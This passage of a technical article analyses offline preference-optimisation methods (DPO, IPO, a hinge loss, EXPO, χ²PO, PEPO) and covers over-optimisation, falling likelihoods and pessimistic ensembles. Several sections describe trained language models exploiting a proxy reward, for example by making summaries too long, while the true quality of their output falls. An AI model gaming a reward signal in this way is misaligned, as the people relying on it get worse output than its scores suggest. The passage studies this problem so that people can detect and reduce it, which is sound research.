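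Perfect accuracy means only that every margin has the right sign. Wills and colleagues study this measure as contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy has shifted, relative to the reference model, towards the response that people prefer. A margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 100, so Zephyr's accuracy shows that the policy fitted its labels but not how far the margins had grown.

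Wills and colleagues also prove that if the average logistic loss on the true preferences exceeds its minimum by ε, accuracy is at most √(2ε) below its best possible value. If the excess is 0.02, for example, accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible. They offer no such guarantee for the quality of generated text.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also graded both benchmarks, so a model that had overfitted to GPT-4's preferences could still score well. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Nathan Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, called the overfitting label a little premature and noted that people often regard MT-Bench differences of this size as noise. Such noise could equally hide a small decline or a small improvement. Still, three passes over deterministic labels plainly did not ruin the model, although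 a literal reading of the bandit results might suggest they would.

### A decline within a single pass

Overfitting to labels means that a policy memorises the recorded preferences for particular pairs, including mistaken preferences. *Over-optimisation* means that the real quality of a policy's responses falls as training moves it further from the reference model, even though the training loss may still be improving. A policy can over-optimise without memorising anything, for example by learning that people like longer summaries and making its summaries far too long.

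Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for this decline in offline training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used Reddit summaries and Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each size separately with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, using seven values of β for each loss. Each of the 63 combinations was trained for one pass over 92,000 comparisons. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

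For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. The policies with the weakest penalties often did best after a quarter of the pass, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. With batches of 128, a quarter of the pass is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150.

Each comparison appeared only once, so the decline can't have come from repeated training on the same labels. That makes it a separate problem from the one in the bandit experiments, where the policy trained on each pair tens of thousands of times. Zephyr's scores, by contrast, held up through three passes at the same peak learning rate. The two studies differ in base model, data and evaluation, so the reason for the contrast is unclear. Perhaps summaries are easier to spoil by making them too long.

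With only 256 posts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two individual checkpoints may mean little. The evidence lies in the repetition of the same hump across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues fitted it with a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the measure of quality, and a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain disappears entirely at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. This formula halved the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall without establishing this particular shape.

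### Length and other shared patterns

The length results suggest that a network learns shared patterns before it memorises individual labels. Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries from each policy and measured how well a summary's length alone predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones. At every size, length explained more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy near the reference model. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity, or one kept near the reference model, relies on the simplest features that separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

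Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove the hump, and the researchers thought it might even make over-optimisation worse. Length is therefore only one of the patterns that a policy can exaggerate.

*Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes growing response length to overfitting. On this account, DPO pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero and suppresses everything about that response, good or bad, including the end-of-text token, so the policy fails to stop. This could happen, but responses would also grow longer if the labels generally favoured longer ones, even without overfitting to individual pairs, so growing length alone can't show which explanation is right.

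The same paper predicts that a suitable β will keep the overfitting under control, whereas Azar and colleagues argue that β makes no difference to DPO's optimum when preferences are deterministic. Both claims can be true, because real training runs stop long before the optimum. In the Pythia experiments, the final KL divergence clearly depended on β for every loss, including DPO.

### DPO, IPO and a hinge loss compared

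Rafailov and colleagues wrote all three losses as functions of βm:

| Loss | Formula | Lowest at | Push at the start | Push beyond m = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | no finite margin | β/2 | forward, fading |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | every m ≥ 1/β | β | none |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | m = 1/β | 2β | backward, growing |

Two of these differ from the original methods. The hinge loss replaces SLiC-HF's raw margin with m and drops the imitation term, and the IPO target is twice the original.

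DPO and the hinge loss performed similarly. IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model did poorly under all three losses, moving much further from the reference model and deteriorating almost immediately.

IPO's lower KL divergence at the same β is partly due to scale. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 10, and DPO still pushes the margin upwards at that point. A fair comparison needs policies with the same KL divergence, so the claim that IPO over-optimises less is more informative than its lower KL divergence at the same β.

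The hinge loss's gradient for a pair vanishes at the same margin that IPO targets, but its results resembled DPO's, so a finite target alone doesn't explain why IPO did better in these runs. A plausible explanation is that updates for other pairs, which share the same parameters, push a margin past its target, and IPO then reduces it while the hinge loss does not. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the two losses' gradients also change differently as the margin approaches the target.

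The evidence for IPO's advantage is fairly narrow. The researchers varied β but used only one learning rate, and the best learning rate may differ between losses. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data and found the same hump for DPO and the hinge loss, but did not report results for IPO. They also did not vary how deterministic the labels were. A direct test of Azar and colleagues' explanation would be to train on the same pairs, first with one label each and then with many, and measure whether DPO's disadvantage shrinks.

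The usual training statistics did not predict which policies were good. For DPO and the hinge loss, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had much relationship with the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly and positively related to the win rate, but only because larger models both fitted the data better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared. Deciding when to stop training therefore requires generating responses and judging them.

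### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A comparison between DPO and IPO also depends on how the software computes the log-probability of a response. The derivation of IPO requires the sum of the token log-probabilities, but some implementations may divide this sum by the number of tokens, which changes what β means.

Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and β = 0.1, so the original IPO target, 1/(2β), is 5. When log-probabilities are summed over tokens, the preferred response's log-probability has to rise by 5 relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred response's rises by 2.5 and the rejected one's falls by 2.5, each token's log-probability changes by an average of 2.5/200, or 0.0125, so a typical token becomes about 1% more or less likely.

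With averages, the policy would have to change drastically to reach the target, because the gap per token has to reach 5, which makes the total margin 1,000. If the preferred response starts with an average log-probability of −1 per token, it can gain at most 1 per token on average, since no probability can exceed 100%. The remaining 4 has to come from the rejected response, whose tokens must become about 55 times less likely on average.

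The algebra shows the size of the difference. For two responses of length T,

(m/T − 1/(2β))² = (m − T/(2β))² / T².

Averaging therefore has the same optimum as summing with β replaced by β/T. In the example, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.0005. IPO's optimal policy can change the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/β), and this limit rises from e^10 to e^2000. Keeping the total target at 5 while averaging would require a β of 20.

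Averaging also sets the target per token instead of per response, so the total target grows with length. At β = 0.1, the total target is 250 for a pair of 50-token responses and 1,000 for a pair of 200-token responses. With summing, it is 5 for both pairs. If the preferred and rejected responses differ in length, averaging also weights their log-probabilities differently, and no single change to β converts one loss into the other.

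The two versions also start training at different speeds. For the 200-token pair, the initial gradient with respect to the total margin has magnitude 10 with sums and 0.05 with averages. A short run with averaged log-probabilities could therefore stay close to the reference model, even though its target is 200 times further away. Adam would offset much of this difference. IPO results at β = 0.1 are hard to compare without knowing which version produced them.

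### Preferred responses that become less likely

Even with summed log-probabilities and a sensible target, IPO fixes only the difference between two changes. Take the pair from the earlier sections, in which the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 5, and both of these policies reach it:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | IPO loss |
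|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 25 |
| Policy 1 | −39 | −42 | 5 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | −60 | −63 | 5 | 0 |

The second policy has made the preferred response about 500 million times less likely than it was. Its loss is still zero because the rejected response's probability has fallen by an even larger factor.

Several groups have seen both responses lose probability during offline training. Rafailov and colleagues cite the work on Smaug, a family of models from 2024, for this observation about DPO. It sounds like a failure, but they argue that some decline is normal. Engineers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model then reproduces their distribution, averaging over the preferred responses in the data is the same as averaging over the reference model's own responses, so

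average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average on the left can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. (The two models are in the opposite order to the one in the RLHF penalty.) Suppose the preferred response is A half the time and B the other half, and the reference model produces them in the same proportions. If the policy moves to 80% A and 20% B, the log-probability of A rises by 0.47 and that of B falls by 0.92. The average change is −0.22, even if A is the better response and the policy has improved.

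Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rates against the square root of this decline on held-out data. Win rates rose at first and fell once the decline passed a certain point, much as they did when plotted against the ordinary KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that likelihoods can fall while the model improves, and that in the standard procedure they must fall for it to improve. Whether they must fall depends on how closely the reference model matches the preferred responses. If supervised fine-tuning stopped early, the policy could still learn to imitate those responses better, and their average log-probability could rise.

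This argument explains why an engineer shouldn't stop a training run just because preferred responses have become less likely. But it doesn't establish where the lost probability goes. Some may move to other good responses that people never compared, and some to text that nobody would want.

### Probability outside the data

Rafailov and colleagues tracked the probability directly in a small experiment. They built a tree in which a policy makes three successive choices, each among three actions, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of the three, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

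All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, usually concentrating it on a few of them. The preferred sequence could lose much of its probability. DPO's results varied between runs, and in one run it kept a good deal of probability on the preferred sequence. Changing β had no consistent effect. The experiment used one preference pair and a tiny network, so its shortage of data was more extreme than in practice, but a real dataset also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

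Rafailov and colleagues also prove that such losses can have infinitely many minima that favour responses outside the data. One condition is that every prompt has some response missing from the dataset. The other is that the log-probabilities of the stored responses can change without altering any margin. They consider this second condition harder to satisfy and illustrate it with conflicting labels, where A beats B once and B beats A once. But any pair whose responses appear in no other comparison satisfies it, because lowering both log-probabilities equally leaves the margin unchanged. The result therefore applies directly to IPO on ordinary data with one label per pair. (DPO has no minimum on such a pair, although the same freedom exists at every value of its loss.)

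They suggest a further reason why a small β might make matters worse. One can read a language model's output for each possible next token, multiplied by β, as an estimate Q of the reward still to come. The value of an unfinished response then combines the estimates for all the possible next tokens:

V = β log Σ exp(Q/β).

The sum includes tokens that never follow this text in the data, and their estimates may be wrong. Suppose three tokens are possible, all with a true value of 0, and the model overestimates an unseen one by 1. This raises V by 0.45 at β = 1 and by 0.89 at β = 0.1, because V approaches the highest estimate as β shrinks. The error also affects the estimates for earlier tokens. This resembles a well-known difficulty in offline reinforcement learning, but the researchers offer this explanation as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

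### One penalty for every prompt

*Explicit Preference Optimization* identifies a limitation that DPO and IPO share even when the data cover every response. Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the policy on the second group without making it worse on the first.

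The reason is easy to see with two responses. Let 80% of people prefer A on both of two prompts, and take as the ideal a policy that gives A 80% of the time. With β = 1, the exact optima give A these probabilities:

| | Reference model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt where the reference model is ideal | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Prompt where it is indifferent | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Both losses measure the margin from the reference model, so a policy that matches the reference always has a margin of zero. The labels favour A on both prompts, so both losses raise A's probability on each. DPO overshoots on the first prompt and exactly corrects the error on the second. IPO overshoots less on the first but corrects much less of the error on the second.

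Whether 0.94 counts as damage depends on the goal. A company that wants to please as many users as possible might want the model to give A more often. The RLHF objective has the same property, since its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) whatever their initial values. The theorem therefore identifies a problem with how these methods use the reference model, which adding a critic or a separate reward model would not fix. The paper proposes other losses, called EXPO, that avoid the trade-off, and it reports higher win rates than DPO-based models on real preference data.

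### A likelihood term on the preferred response

The simplest remedy for falling likelihoods is to add an imitation term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(βm) − λ log π(y_w).

SLiC-HF already had a term of this kind. In the example above, the margin alone doesn't distinguish Policy 1 from Policy 2. With λ = 0.1, the new term adds 2.1 more to the loss under Policy 2, because the preferred response's log-probability is 21 lower there.

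The term acts only on stored responses. Raising one response's log-probability from −40 to −39 uses almost none of the total probability, leaving plenty for unwanted text. Any wider benefit has to come through the network's shared parameters, which let training on good responses make similar ones more likely.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) compares DPO with and without this term for two versions of Llama 3 8B. The scores are averages over eight downstream tasks. I calculated the starting scores from the reported changes.

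| | Before training | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 55.1 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| Instruct version | 62.5 | 62.1 | 64.2 |

The likelihood term made no real difference to the base version. On the instruct version, which had already been through other fine-tuning, plain DPO slightly lowered the average, while DPO with the likelihood term raised it. These tasks measure general ability and don't measure how much probability moved outside the data.

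### Penalties on what the policy writes

A KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model acts directly on the unwanted text. HyPO, the hybrid method described earlier, improved on DPO by using such a penalty, but it requires sampling during training.

Other methods stay offline but are designed to be *pessimistic*, meaning that they discount apparent rewards where the data give little support. One of them, χ²PO, uses the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio and so penalises large increases for rare responses far more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 10%, it adds about 1.15 to the KL divergence but about 10,000 to the χ² divergence.

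*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) explains that χ²PO and DPO with a likelihood term have stronger guarantees than plain DPO. Policies trained with either method can compete with any policy that the data cover well, without the global coverage that DPO needs. But the proofs assume that the training responses came from the reference model, or that the engineer has another model whose responses the data cover. UltraFeedback breaks this assumption because some of its responses came from proprietary models whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

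### PEPO

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, short for pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation, which needs no such knowledge. It works as follows.

1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each subset. To save memory, each policy is a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, on top of the same language model. The loss is −log σ(βm + λ), where the positive shift λ lowers the margin that a given loss requires.
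3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, and rescale these values to sum to one.

The third step includes a correction for each prompt, which the following example leaves out. Suppose two policies have learned about responses A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Second policy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
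| Lower of the two | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After rescaling | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The first policy has moved a lot of probability to C, perhaps because nothing in its data discouraged this. The second policy has not, so the combined policy rarely produces C.

Rescaling over every possible text is infeasible, so PEPO can sample a response from one of the policies and then accept or reject it. The acceptance probability is the lowest probability that any policy assigns to the response, divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. In the example, this accepts 65% of responses. The paper's bound is then log(1/δ)/0.65 attempts for a failure probability of δ, or about seven attempts at δ = 0.01. Two policies may overlap much less on long responses, which would require more attempts. Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that rescales at each token and needs less computation.

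PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that PEPO is compared with. It holds for a finite table of prompts and responses, and it restricts every policy to values of βm between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward, so it excludes infinite margins by assumption.

Without it, the ensemble would do little about a single deterministic label. Suppose only the first policy has seen a pair, and it gives the preferred response 0.99 and the rejected one 0.01. The second policy has learned nothing about this prompt and gives each 0.5. Taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.5 and 0.01, which rescale to 0.98 and 0.02. This rule stops one policy from promoting a response by itself, but one policy can still push a response's probability close to zero. PEPO also can't help when all the policies make the same mistake, which is possible because they start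 from the same model.

In experiments by Barla and colleagues, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also performed well with the larger Yi-34B. The size of the shift λ hardly affected the results within the range they tried, while the number of policies mattered more. PEPO trains offline and needs no reward model, but generating each response requires probabilities from several policies.
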